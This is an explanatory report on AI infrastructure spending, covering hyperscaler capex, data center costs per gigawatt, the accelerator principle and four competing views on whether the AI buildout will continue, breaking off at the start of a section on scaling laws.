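# Will AI keep driving infrastructure investment, and what could stop it?

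## How demand for AI turns into spending on chips, data centers and power

AI infrastructure consists of specialized chips, the data centers that house them, and the generators, substations and power lines that supply them with electricity. Companies pay for it out of capital spending (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets. The four largest spenders, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, expect their combined capex to exceed $700 billion in 2026, mostly for data centers and the equipment inside them. They are building ahead of the revenue because they believe AI will keep improving and customers will want much more of it.

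### Who pays whom

The product bought and sold along the way is compute, the computing power used for AI. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Compute has two main uses, training and inference. Training makes a model, and the developer has to pay for it before selling anything. Inference is running the finished model for users, so its cost rises with use.

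*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy paper (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), describes how money flows from those users to suppliers. People and firms pay AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, by subscription or per million tokens (a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word). Many labs own few data centers, so they rent compute from cloud companies, by the chip-hour or under long negotiated contracts. The largest cloud companies, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta (which mostly serves itself) and Oracle. Newer firms such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, borrow to build AI data centers and rent them out. Both groups pay builders, equipment makers and electric utilities, and buy chips from designers such as Nvidia, which pay factories in Taiwan and Korea to make them.

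At a data center site in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI uses the computers, Oracle owns the Nvidia chips inside them, and a developer called Crusoe put up the buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion.

Other companies both supply and use computing capacity. Google and Meta run their own work in their own data centers. Microsoft rents capacity to OpenAI and from CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, a competitor, according to Epoch AI's list of owners and users. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Ownership is more concentrated than use, with five hyperscalers holding about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

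Economists call the scarcest input at any moment the binding constraint, meaning that only more of that input would raise output. For Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, it seems to have been finished data center space. The company cut its forecast of 2026 capex from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). So late deliveries can make a company spend less than it planned even when it has customers and cash.

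### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures the size of data centers in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. One gigawatt would supply around a million American homes. Some figures count only IT power, which the servers and network use. Others cover the whole facility, including cooling, and are typically 1.2 to 1.4 times as large. Confusing the two can change an estimate of cost per gigawatt by a fifth or more.

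A widely repeated figure for Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, is $35 billion for 1.1 GW. More buildings have since opened, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* now gives $39.3 billion for 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power. Two sites use other chips: Abilene, at $31.2 billion for 824 MW, and a site full of Google TPUs, which Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* puts at $12.6 billion for 333 MW. All three work out at $38 billion per gigawatt because Epoch AI applies one rate to every site, whatever the hardware, as its *Methodology* explains. Their agreement is therefore no evidence about chip prices. The rate is made up of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. A year earlier it was $44 billion.

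In late 2025, the research firm Bernstein estimated that data center capacity built with Nvidia's GB200 systems costs $35 billion per gigawatt, according to Investing.com's summary, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). GPUs accounted for 39% of that and networking for about 13%. Mechanical and electrical equipment made up close to a third, including roughly 6% for generators and turbines and 5% for transformers. Nvidia's gross profit alone was about 29% of the total. Custom chips carry thinner margins, and Bernstein thought they would cut the total by about 19%.

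Newer hardware costs more. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The 3,557 racks, at about $9.1 million each, account for $32 billion of that, which leaves about $15 billion for everything else.

| Estimate | Hardware | Cost per gigawatt |
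|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, late 2025 | Custom chips | about $28 billion |
| Bernstein, late 2025 | Nvidia GB200 | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | One rate for all chips | $38 billion |
| Foxconn | Nvidia Vera Rubin | up to $47 billion |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Its own systems | $50–60 billion |

Bernstein says its figure differs from Nvidia's because Nvidia was probably looking ahead to later, more expensive generations. Foxconn's number is consistent with that explanation.

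A data center that costs less per gigawatt can still cost more per unit of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene holds about 1.24 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power, while Amazon's New Carlisle holds about 0.79 million. A 19% saving on Amazon's chips would not make up that difference. The comparison is a little unfair to Amazon, because Trainium2 is the older design and peak speed is a rough guide to useful work. The next phase at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI expects to use Trainium3, should provide just over a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

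Electricity is a small part of spending on AI infrastructure. Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt site's power costs $1.3 billion a year, using a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. But a site earns nothing from its chips without power, so the supply of electricity can still be what limits investment.

### What the companies spend

Fitzgerald counted $210 billion in capital spending by the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

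| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). They have so far given no figures for 2027, only phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending that year is likely to reach a trillion dollars.

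These totals are an imperfect measure of AI investment. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only about two thirds of the company's third-quarter capex. The four-company total also leaves out Oracle, the neoclouds and all companies outside the United States. Alphabet gives the most useful breakdown, with about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure going to servers and networking and 35% to data centers.

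Announced plans also run ahead of construction. In *Bottlenecked*, Hall (2026), an economist at the Canadian bank TD, counts only 60% to 70% of announced AI spending in her forecast of American business investment, because of shortages, delays and rising costs. The four companies' own forecasts for 2026 look more achievable than that discount might suggest, because they had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September and another quarter like the last one would bring them into their forecast range. The discount probably matters more for 2027, and for how much working capacity the money buys.

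*Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs paper by Lee and Greenbaum (2026), projects $7.6 trillion of AI infrastructure spending between 2026 and 2031, a figure that many people cite. In its baseline, annual spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Lee and Greenbaum began with Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's future data center sales, assumed that Nvidia gets 75% of all spending on compute, and worked out the buildings and power that so many chips would need. Their unit costs are $80,500 per GPU with its share of the server, $15 million per megawatt of data center and $2,500 per kilowatt of new power supply. At those prices, a gigawatt of IT power costs roughly $45 billion to $48 billion, close to Foxconn's figure for the same generation of chips.

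The baseline therefore restates in dollars what analysts already expected Nvidia to sell. It is no independent check on demand, and Lee and Greenbaum call it a scenario, not a forecast. What interests them is how far the total moves when the assumptions change:

- The useful life of chips matters most, because faster replacement can add hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Data centers are getting dearer. An older cloud facility cost around $10 million per megawatt, and the next generation may cost $15 million to $20 million.
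- A shift to cheaper custom chips lowers the total only if buyers want a fixed amount of compute. If they respond to lower prices by using more, as the baseline roughly assumes, the shift changes who earns the profit and leaves total spending about where it was.
- Delays in getting power, labor and equipment mostly postpone spending. Long enough delays could make investors doubt the demand as well, and then companies would cancel projects.

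The split between training and inference, the price of memory and the use of on-site power plants affect some companies' profits, but in this model they barely change total spending.

### Built, used and worth building

People arguing about "the AI boom" often treat at least three questions as one: whether companies will build a great deal of infrastructure, whether customers will use it, and whether the next dollar invested will earn more than it costs to raise.

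Capex figures show how much companies are building, but they are weak evidence of demand, since companies have built plenty of things that nobody needed. There is good evidence that AI data centers are being used at present. Carpinelli and colleagues found existing ones running at close to full capacity in late 2025, and Hood's remark about demand a year later is consistent with this.

Returns are harder to judge, partly because they depend on which rent one uses. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs cost about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, while cloud companies quoted $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one. At those prices, a full data center pays for itself in about a year. But a lab that rents a whole gigawatt pays far less than the quoted price. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a post on the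 forum LessWrong, estimates that one large contract for Google's TPUs is worth about $12 billion a year for five years, for 1.2 GW of total power. At that rent, it would take two to three years to recover the building cost of $28 billion to $38 billion, before any running costs. This is a decent return if the chips last and the tenant keeps paying.

Even if existing sites earn a healthy return, a new one can be profitable for its owner while adding less to the industry's total rent than it costs. Suppose ten identical gigawatt sites each earn $12 billion a year in rent, and an eleventh pushes the rent down to $11 billion per site. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including capital, so the new site's owner makes a profit of about $2.5 billion. But the ten older sites now earn $1 billion less each, so the industry's total rent rises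 only from $120 billion to $121 billion. The industry spends about $8.5 billion more a year to collect $1 billion more in rent, even though every site is full.

### The accelerator

There is another way for construction to falter while customers are happy. Builders add capacity when demand grows, so the amount they build follows the growth of demand, not its level. Economists call this the accelerator principle. In any year,

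construction = increase in capacity needed + replacement of what wears out.

Construction can fall while demand is still growing. Suppose an industry has 100 units of capacity, all in use, and a fifth of its capacity retires each year. If demand doubles, builders add 100 units and replace 20, so they build 120. If demand then grows by 20% the next year, from 200 to 240, they add 40 units and replace 40, so they build 80, a third less than the year before.

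| Year | Growth of demand | Added | Replaced | Built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Second | 20% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Second, if growth is 40% | 40% | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Second, if growth stops | 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

After demand doubles, it has to grow by another 40% just to keep builders as busy as they were. Chip orders can therefore fall even if nobody stops using AI. This makes rising use weak evidence that orders will hold up, and if orders did fall, that would be little reason to conclude that AI had disappointed its users.

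Purchases swing more for assets that last longer, because replacement makes up less of the demand for them. Alphabet assigns its servers a life of about six years. The slowdown in the example would cut purchases of equipment with a six-year life by 37%, and purchases of buildings that last 20 years by 52%. By this arithmetic, construction firms and makers of power equipment are more exposed to slower growth than Nvidia is, even though chips take the larger share of the money.

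Unlike in the example, builders currently have a backlog, so they could stay busy for a while after growth slowed. But they also order years ahead based on forecasts, so a lower forecast can shrink orders before use has slowed. The example also counts units of compute rather than the dollars that investors track, and the price of a unit keeps falling.

Capital spending at the four big companies is growing by just over 75% in 2026, and Fitzgerald's figure of $1 trillion would mean growth of about 37% in 2027. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline has growth averaging only 16% a year through 2031. For construction to keep rising at even that pace, capacity must keep growing without a sharp slowdown.

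## Four views on whether the building will continue

The Nasdaq, an American stock index dominated by technology companies, fell 10% in the third week of November 2026, and its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, points out that Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

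People who follow the industry explain that combination in four ways. Some think shortages are keeping the industry from serving all its customers. Others think revenue will never cover the spending. A third group thinks better algorithms will make much of the planned capacity unnecessary. A fourth expects AI to succeed but many of its financiers to lose money.

*An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) cites forecasts that give a baseline for comparing the four views. The forecasts put the five hyperscalers' capital spending at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in each year from 2027 through 2030. Although that sounds very bullish, spending would rise about 25% in 2027 and then stay flat for three years.

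### More customers than computers

Cloud executives say they sell capacity about as fast as they can install it. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that the company installs an AI chip roughly every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year. "Customers are gobbling it up," he said, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon earnings preview* that customers had already booked the capacity of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027. AWS revenue grew 39.3% in the third quarter, to $46 billion. Chen (2026) notes in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* that growth had sped up for six quarters in a row and that operating income rose 55%.

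Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the same quarter despite the supplier delays, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Microsoft has also been rationing chips, supplying its own assistant, Copilot, before Azure's customers, according to a July report, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026). Making paying customers wait suggests that Microsoft is short of chips.

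If buyers would pay for more than suppliers can deliver, the supply of energy, chips and capital determines how fast companies can build. The seller of the scarcest input can also charge a high price. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the third quarter, according to figures in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and Ma reports that SK Hynix, the Korean memory maker, far exceeded earnings forecasts.

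Buyers outside AI feel the same shortage. Microsoft's sales of devices and Windows licenses fell 22% from a year earlier, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, blamed higher computer prices caused by the rising cost of memory and storage. Profits can shift with the bottleneck. Nvidia expects its gross margin to slip to 71–72% in the current quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's filing. That margin is still very high for a hardware company.

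Jassy justifies Amazon's spending by the size of the business he thinks it will create. He expects AWS to grow by 40% or more in both 2027 and 2028, and to bring in over $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion from today's $184 billion would take growth of about 40% a year over five years, but only 18% a year over ten. By the accelerator principle, these two paths to the same revenue imply very different amounts of construction along the way.

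Much of this future revenue is already under contract. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, reports from the same call that AWS has a backlog of $578 billion. That is a little over three years of sales at the current rate. Such contracts are better evidence of demand from the cloud companies' customers than of demand from the people who use AI. For example, Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, found in Anthropic's prospectus that the company has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computers between November 2026 and May 2033, whether it uses them or not. This commitment is good evidence of Microsoft's revenue for as long as Anthropic can pay, but weaker evidence that end users will want so much computing in 2033.

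The executives also sell what they say is scarce, so their statements should be read with some skepticism. Some analysts who don't sell it agree with them. Croucher reports that Dan Ives, a technology analyst, called November's fall in share prices a "panic driven sell-off" and advised his clients not to sell. In July, Nadella would not call the boom a bubble, but he said it would end badly unless AI raises economic output.

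For shortages to keep setting the pace through 2030, several things have to hold together:

- What customers are willing to spend grows at least as fast as suppliers can add capacity.
- AI labs can earn or raise enough money to honor the contracts they have signed.
- More compute keeps producing better AI, or at least AI that people use more.
- Chips, memory and power arrive gradually. If several shortages ended in the same year, a glut could follow even with healthy demand.
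- Capital stays available. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, so its plans already rely on money from elsewhere.

If all this is right, capital spending from 2027 to 2030 should rise and fall with equipment deliveries. Companies would spend less than they budgeted when equipment is late and catch up when it arrives. AWS would meet Jassy's forecast of 40% growth, and owners of older chips could still rent them out at close to today's prices, because customers who couldn't get new chips would settle for old ones.

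Whether a cut in capital spending refutes the argument depends on the rent for computing at the time. If companies build less because they cannot get parts, capacity stays tight and rents hold or rise, whereas a loss of customer interest would make rents fall. Falling rents across the industry while suppliers are still delivering late would refute the argument about as clearly as anything could.

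### How a shortage might make the boom last longer

Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, agrees that the boom faces financial, physical and political constraints. Investors doubt the returns, the grid cannot supply enough power, and voters object to data centers. But in a note that Ma quotes, he calls these constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". When capital is harder to get, companies choose their projects more carefully, and fewer build things nobody needs. Yardeni expects the hyperscalers to keep their access to finance because their balance sheets are strong. The neoclouds' borrowing costs have soared, and some may have to pull back.

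Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Treasury Partners, makes a similar prediction. Croucher quotes him as saying that slower spending would leave the hyperscalers with more cash and "extend the cycle over a longer time period".

Paul Kedrosky (2026) writes in *Three Graphs on Texas's Data Center Supply Chain Consequences* that the backlash against data centers might save AI companies "from themselves". In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) illustrate his point with the example of an industry that can support 100 new data centers but plans 1,000. If opposition stops many of the other 900, it spares investors from paying for them.

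Suppose an industry has 100 units of capacity and expects to need 400, but will need only 300.

| | No bottleneck | Suppliers can deliver 50 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| Units added each year | 150 | 50 |
| Years of building | 2 | 4 |
| Final capacity | 400 | 300 |
| Idle units | 100 | 0 |

Without a bottleneck, the companies reach 400 units before they discover their mistake, and then construction stops. With a bottleneck, they are still building when demand levels off, so they can stop in time. The boom lasts twice as long but adds 200 units instead of 300, and customers wait several years for capacity they would have paid for. A longer boom is good for lenders and probably for the stock market, but a company that sells transformers or chips might prefer the shorter one.

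The argument that shortages prevent waste is hard to reconcile with the cloud executives' claim that demand exceeds anything that can be built. If the executives are right, a shortage only delays useful work. Shortages help only if companies would otherwise build too much, so anyone who makes this argument partly agrees with the people who call the boom a bubble.

The bottleneck also has to restrain orders, but shortages sometimes increase them. Buyers facing a long queue order further ahead, when they know less about demand, and some order more than they need in the hope of getting enough. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Unlike the companies in the example, those that have signed for future deliveries can't easily stop when demand levels off.

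Another drawback of relying on political opposition to limit overbuilding is that voters block the projects they dislike, which are not necessarily the unprofitable ones. They may well stop a good project near a city but not oppose a speculative one in the desert.

Economists at Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, see another benefit in going slower. In a note that Ma quotes, they argue that less demand for chips would hold down the prices of consumer electronics, ease inflation through the end of the decade and take some pressure off long-term interest rates. Lower rates would make data centers cheaper to finance.

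If Yardeni and Saperstein are right, spending will continue through 2030 but fall short of current plans, with few write-offs or abandoned sites. A surge of idle capacity despite the shortages would count against their view, as would constraints that tighten too far. Yardeni warns that stocks could fall further if any of these constraints worsens, because AI now drives so much of American profits and growth.

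### Revenue that can't arrive

In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, Dean Baker (2026) makes the most direct case that the spending cannot pay off. Baker is an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, which published the article in November. He finds it almost impossible to imagine OpenAI and Anthropic earning the $1 trillion or more a year they would need to be profitable. In *On the Money* (Baker, 2026), he calls $1 trillion the bare minimum for breaking even and thinks $1.5 trillion is more likely.

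"The key issue is that AI is cheap," Baker writes. The labs charge high prices for their best models, but he thinks almost nobody needs them. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these can do the vast majority of what people want from AI. A company that runs one on its own computers also keeps its data to itself. The American labs sell cheap models too, but Baker doubts that they can earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year from them.

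He starts with the price of output tokens, the text a model writes. He quotes $10 to $40 per million for leading American models and $0.28 to $6 for the top Chinese ones, figures he took from an answer by Google's Gemini. A million tokens is enough for about 75 papers of 20 pages each, which would cost 47 cents in total with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash, a small Chinese model. OpenAI and Anthropic charge 50 cents per million for their cheapest models. At that price, they would have to sell a quintillion tokens (a one followed by 18 zeros) to bring in $500 billion. That many tokens would make 75 trillion papers, or roughly 9,000 a year for every person on Earth.

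So the labs can charge a high price that few will pay or a low price that no plausible volume could make up for. Baker adds that their revenue growth has slowed sharply since the second quarter of 2026, even though they need very fast growth to pay for the leases they have signed.

The multiplication is right, but papers are a misleading unit, because an AI agent on a long task may read and write a great deal of text that no person sees. The same $500 billion could also come from 100 million workers if their employers paid $5,000 a year for each worker's AI. That is a lot of money, but it isn't absurd in the way that 75 trillion papers is. Whether employers will pay it depends on what the work is worth to them and on how close the cheap alternatives come. Baker's case is strongest on the second point. The trillion-dollar requirement is harder to assess, because his article doesn't derive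 it.

Other critics reach the same conclusion for different reasons. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) accepts that language models have value but questions whether they create enough to justify investing trillions of dollars in very large general-purpose models. The economist Servaas Storm, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, predicts that the $5 trillion of data center investment planned for 2026 to 2030 will not pay off, because the cost of running AI is rising faster than the revenue from it. He expects companies to borrow heavily for chips that may be obsolete within two or three years. The research firm Gartner also projects far less AI revenue than infrastructure spending through 2030.

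Storm and Baker describe slightly different problems. In Baker's account, AI has become too cheap for labs to sell at a profit, while in Storm's it costs them too much to run. Both can happen at once if each task gets cheaper while customers run many more of them. A fall in the cost of inference would help with Storm's problem but might make Baker's worse.

Full data centers don't trouble this argument much, since a lab can fill them with its investors' money. The case needs these premises instead:

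- Cheap models stay close enough to the best ones that most customers won't pay extra.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and similar labs account for much of the demand for new data centers. Google and Meta can also earn money from AI through advertising, without selling any tokens.
- Customers' total spending on AI grows too slowly to make up for low prices.
- Investors will stop covering the difference before revenue catches up.

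Baker predicts in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026) that investment in data centers will "slow to a trickle" after a crash and that circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, will unravel. He also says that nobody can predict the timing, which makes his forecast hard to disprove in any single year, though four more years of spending at $1 trillion without a crash would surely disprove it. He would welcome an early crash because, he argues in *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026), a bubble sends money to the wrong places and does more damage the longer it lasts.

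Rapid growth in the labs' revenue would refute him sooner. An industry with revenue of $100 billion a year would have to grow by 78% a year to reach $1 trillion in four years. If the labs kept up roughly that pace without cutting the prices of their best models to what Chinese labs charge, most of his argument would be wrong.

### Customers who change slowly

One can doubt the revenue without thinking that AI is overrated or that frontier models are useless. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also think the pace of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society more than a lack of capability will. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity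 and the internet, which they consider both transformative and "normal".

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so patients won't get new drugs much sooner unless the trials change too. They want researchers to work on such bottlenecks, for instance by studying the obstacles to testing drugs in computer simulations. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which make up a good deal of paid work.

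They do not forecast capital spending. Slow adoption would make data centers unprofitable only if the revenue came too late for their owners to recover their investment. A chip installed in 2027 that lasts six years is finished in 2033. If a hospital group takes until 2035 to reorganize its work around AI, its payments will go to whoever owns the chips in use then. Buildings and power lines last longer, but delay is expensive for their owners too. At an interest rate of 10%, a dollar that arrives five years late is worth 62 cents.

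The productivity figures so far fit this account. MacCarthy and Klaus cite a Bank of England report that found AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. But much of that period predates the strongest current models, so the estimate may be a poor guide to AI's effect in 2027.

On this milder view, spending would level off, or dip and then recover, rather than collapse as Baker expects. Software companies would adopt AI years before hospitals and government offices. This view would be wrong if ordinary companies raised their spending on AI nearly as fast as the models improve, in activities they had to reorganize first. Quick growth among programmers alone would be weak evidence against it, because they can adopt a new tool in an afternoon.

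### Good enough and getting cheaper

MacCarthy and Klaus worry more about developers buying too much compute than about customers paying too little. "For almost all normal business uses, existing models are capable enough," they write. If so, much of the compute that labs want for training is going into improvements that few customers need. They point out that spending on Fable 5, which they describe as Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11% of the revenue from the company's tools. This gives their view some support, but at a steady share, spending on Fable 5 still grows as that revenue grows.

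They argue that the labs keep training anyway because each lab is in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In an example with invented numbers, two labs share a market worth $100 billion. Training a new model costs $30 billion, and a lab that trains while its rival holds back takes $90 billion of the market. Each cell of the table gives both labs' profits in billions of dollars, with Lab A's first.

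| | Lab B trains | Lab B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A trains | 20, 20 | 60, 10 |
| Lab A holds back | 10, 60 | 50, 50 |

Lab A and Lab B each earn more by training, whatever the other does. Both therefore train and earn $20 billion each, when they could have earned $50 billion each if both had held back.

A shortage of data centers can change the result. In this example, a new model gains or preserves $40 billion of revenue for its owner, so training is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. If scarce capacity pushes the cost to $45 billion, both labs do better by not training a new model. The same is true at the original cost if new models improve so little that they gain or preserve only $25 billion. MacCarthy and Klaus expect training to become more expensive and a rival's new model to become less likely to take customers away. Labs could then shift their compute to inference,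 "which is where the revenue is in any case".

The real contest has more than two players, and American voters have no say over data centers in China. A shortage could even intensify the race for a while, if a lab thinks whoever secures the last available capacity will gain a lasting lead.

Jassy expects models to converge as well. According to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, he told investors that six to eight of them could handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years. Jassy, who is spending $220 billion this year, sees good-enough models as a reason to build more data centers. Amazon's Bedrock service offers customers many companies' models, and if those models become interchangeable, the cloud that hosts them gains bargaining power over the labs that make them.

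Whether he or MacCarthy and Klaus draw the right conclusion depends on how much more people use AI as it gets cheaper. The total compute needed is the number of tasks multiplied by the compute per task. Better algorithms reduce the compute per task, as does software that sends easy questions to small models. If the compute per task fell by 60% in a year, customers would have to run two and a half times as many tasks to keep the same chips busy. If they ran three times as many, the industry would need more chips than before. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use that follows a one percent fall in price. Efficiency would leave capacity idle only if that elasticity were below one or something else were holding use back.

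MacCarthy and Klaus doubt that the recent rise in AI use can go on indefinitely, because companies have become cautious about letting employees use AI without limits and many are moving from expensive frontier models to open-weight ones. Goldman Sachs, for example, has barred employees who are not engineers from its advanced AI tools, out of concern about risk, expense and productivity. MacCarthy and Klaus also admit that concentrating on inference may not work as a business strategy. For now, though, use is still growing quickly at Amazon, where the number of tokens that customers process through Bedrock rose almost 17-fold in a year, according to 鲍.

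The case for a smaller buildout rests on three claims: today's models are good enough for most of the work customers pay for, use rises more slowly than the compute per task falls, and labs will stop racing each other once competing costs them more than it earns. Baker's argument also emphasizes cheap models. But if Baker is right, the labs cannot pay for the commitments they have made, while MacCarthy and Klaus think labs might become healthier businesses by training less.

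If they are right, labs will devote a shrinking share of their compute to training between now and 2030, and customers will pay a shrinking premium for the newest model. Developers will also cancel the later phases of data center projects, even as token use keeps rising. If customers instead keep paying a large premium for each new frontier model, or if total spending on compute rises whenever the price of a task falls, then efficiency is no reason to build less.

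### When AI succeeds and its builders lose

Croucher thinks AI can thrive even if many of its financiers falter, and he reads November's sell-off as a judgment on how companies have financed the technology. The European Central Bank's November review of financial stability, which he cites, similarly warns that a debt-funded boom may end in overbuilding, wasted capital and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy. The review includes forecasts that capital spending by the largest American technology companies will total about $5.5 trillion by 2030. Free cash flow has turned negative this year at most of the hyperscalers, and the companies are increasingly borrowing to fill the gap, with some of the debt kept off their balance sheets.

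A data center can be full and still lose money. On the estimates in the previous section, a gigawatt site that rents for $12 billion a year costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. If enough new sites open to push rents down by 30%, to $8.4 billion, the owner no longer covers its costs, even with every chip in use. The owner will still keep the chips running, because most of the cost is already spent and power is cheap by comparison, so renting them out at almost any price loses less than switching them off.

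The same goes for whoever takes over the site if the owner goes bankrupt. A buyer who pays half the original cost can charge low rents and still make a profit. Users get cheap computing, and the first owner's shareholders and lenders have paid for part of it. Something similar happened after the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Demand eventually caught up with the networks, but many of the companies that built them had failed by then.

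China may offer a more recent case. Baker notes that an index of its AI and technology shares fell 40% while Chinese models were winning a growing share of the world market. The parallel is loose, because share prices can fall without the data centers themselves losing money, but the case shows that investors can do badly while use is growing.

The losses would fall unevenly. A neocloud that has borrowed to build has much less room for error than Microsoft, which stayed free cash flow positive in the third quarter. Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed their data center loans, but it now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support. That should make Nvidia safer, but it also removes a source of money from the customers who have the fewest alternatives.

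For this to happen, demand has to keep growing so that the capacity gets used, and competition between owners has to pass most of the benefit on to users. Builders must also have borrowed so much, or paid so much for their chips, that they can't wait out a few years of low rents. None of this requires Baker to be right about how useful frontier models are, and shortages could come first. Scarcity and high rents in 2027 might lead companies to build too much for 2029.

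Use would therefore probably rise and rents fall between 2027 and 2030, while some weaker builders would default and stronger companies would buy their sites. Capital spending would drop before recovering as demand absorbed the excess. Croucher suggests watching spending plans, free cash flow and the extra interest that lenders demand on hyperscalers' debt. He thinks a correction would help the industry only if it is limited to share prices, since a credit crisis would do far more harm.

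He would be wrong if most builders earn more than their cost of capital over the whole life of the chips they are buying now, or if builders fail and nobody wants their data centers. The second outcome would favor Baker, so the fate of the first large site to go through bankruptcy should be informative. If a new owner keeps it running at full load, demand for AI has continued after its financiers failed, but if the chips are shut off, that demand never existed.

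### The questions in dispute

| Question | Shortages set the pace | Revenue falls short | Efficiency shrinks the need | Builders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will customers use the planned capacity? | Yes, and they want more | Not at prices that cover its cost | Much of it, no | Yes, eventually |
| What do cheaper models do? | Increase use | Hold down the labs' revenue | Reduce the compute needed | Benefit users more than owners |
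| What limits building? | Chips, power and capital | Investors' patience | The falling value of each new model | Lenders' willingness to carry losses |
| Can revenue repay the spending? | Yes | No, or too late if customers change slowly | Only if companies build less | Not for many of the first owners |
| Who gains most? | Sellers of the scarcest input | Users of cheap AI | Companies that run and apply existing models | Users and later owners |
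| What happens to capital spending by 2030? | It follows deliveries, at $1 trillion a year or more | It collapses, or levels off in the milder version | It falls below plan, with less for training | It drops, then recovers |

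## Whether computing power is what limits AI progress

People who think shortages determine how fast AI improves assume that a model's capability rises with the compute put into it. Compute requires chips, electricity and capital, so on this view the scarcest of these limits AI progress as well as the cloud companies' sales, and anyone who wants better AI has to keep building infrastructure.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, strongly supports the first step. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

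### What scaling laws predict

Researchers call that process pretraining. The model practices predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, along a curve known as a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at Google's AI lab DeepMind, fitted this one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

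L = E + A/N⁰·³⁴ + B/D⁰·²⁸

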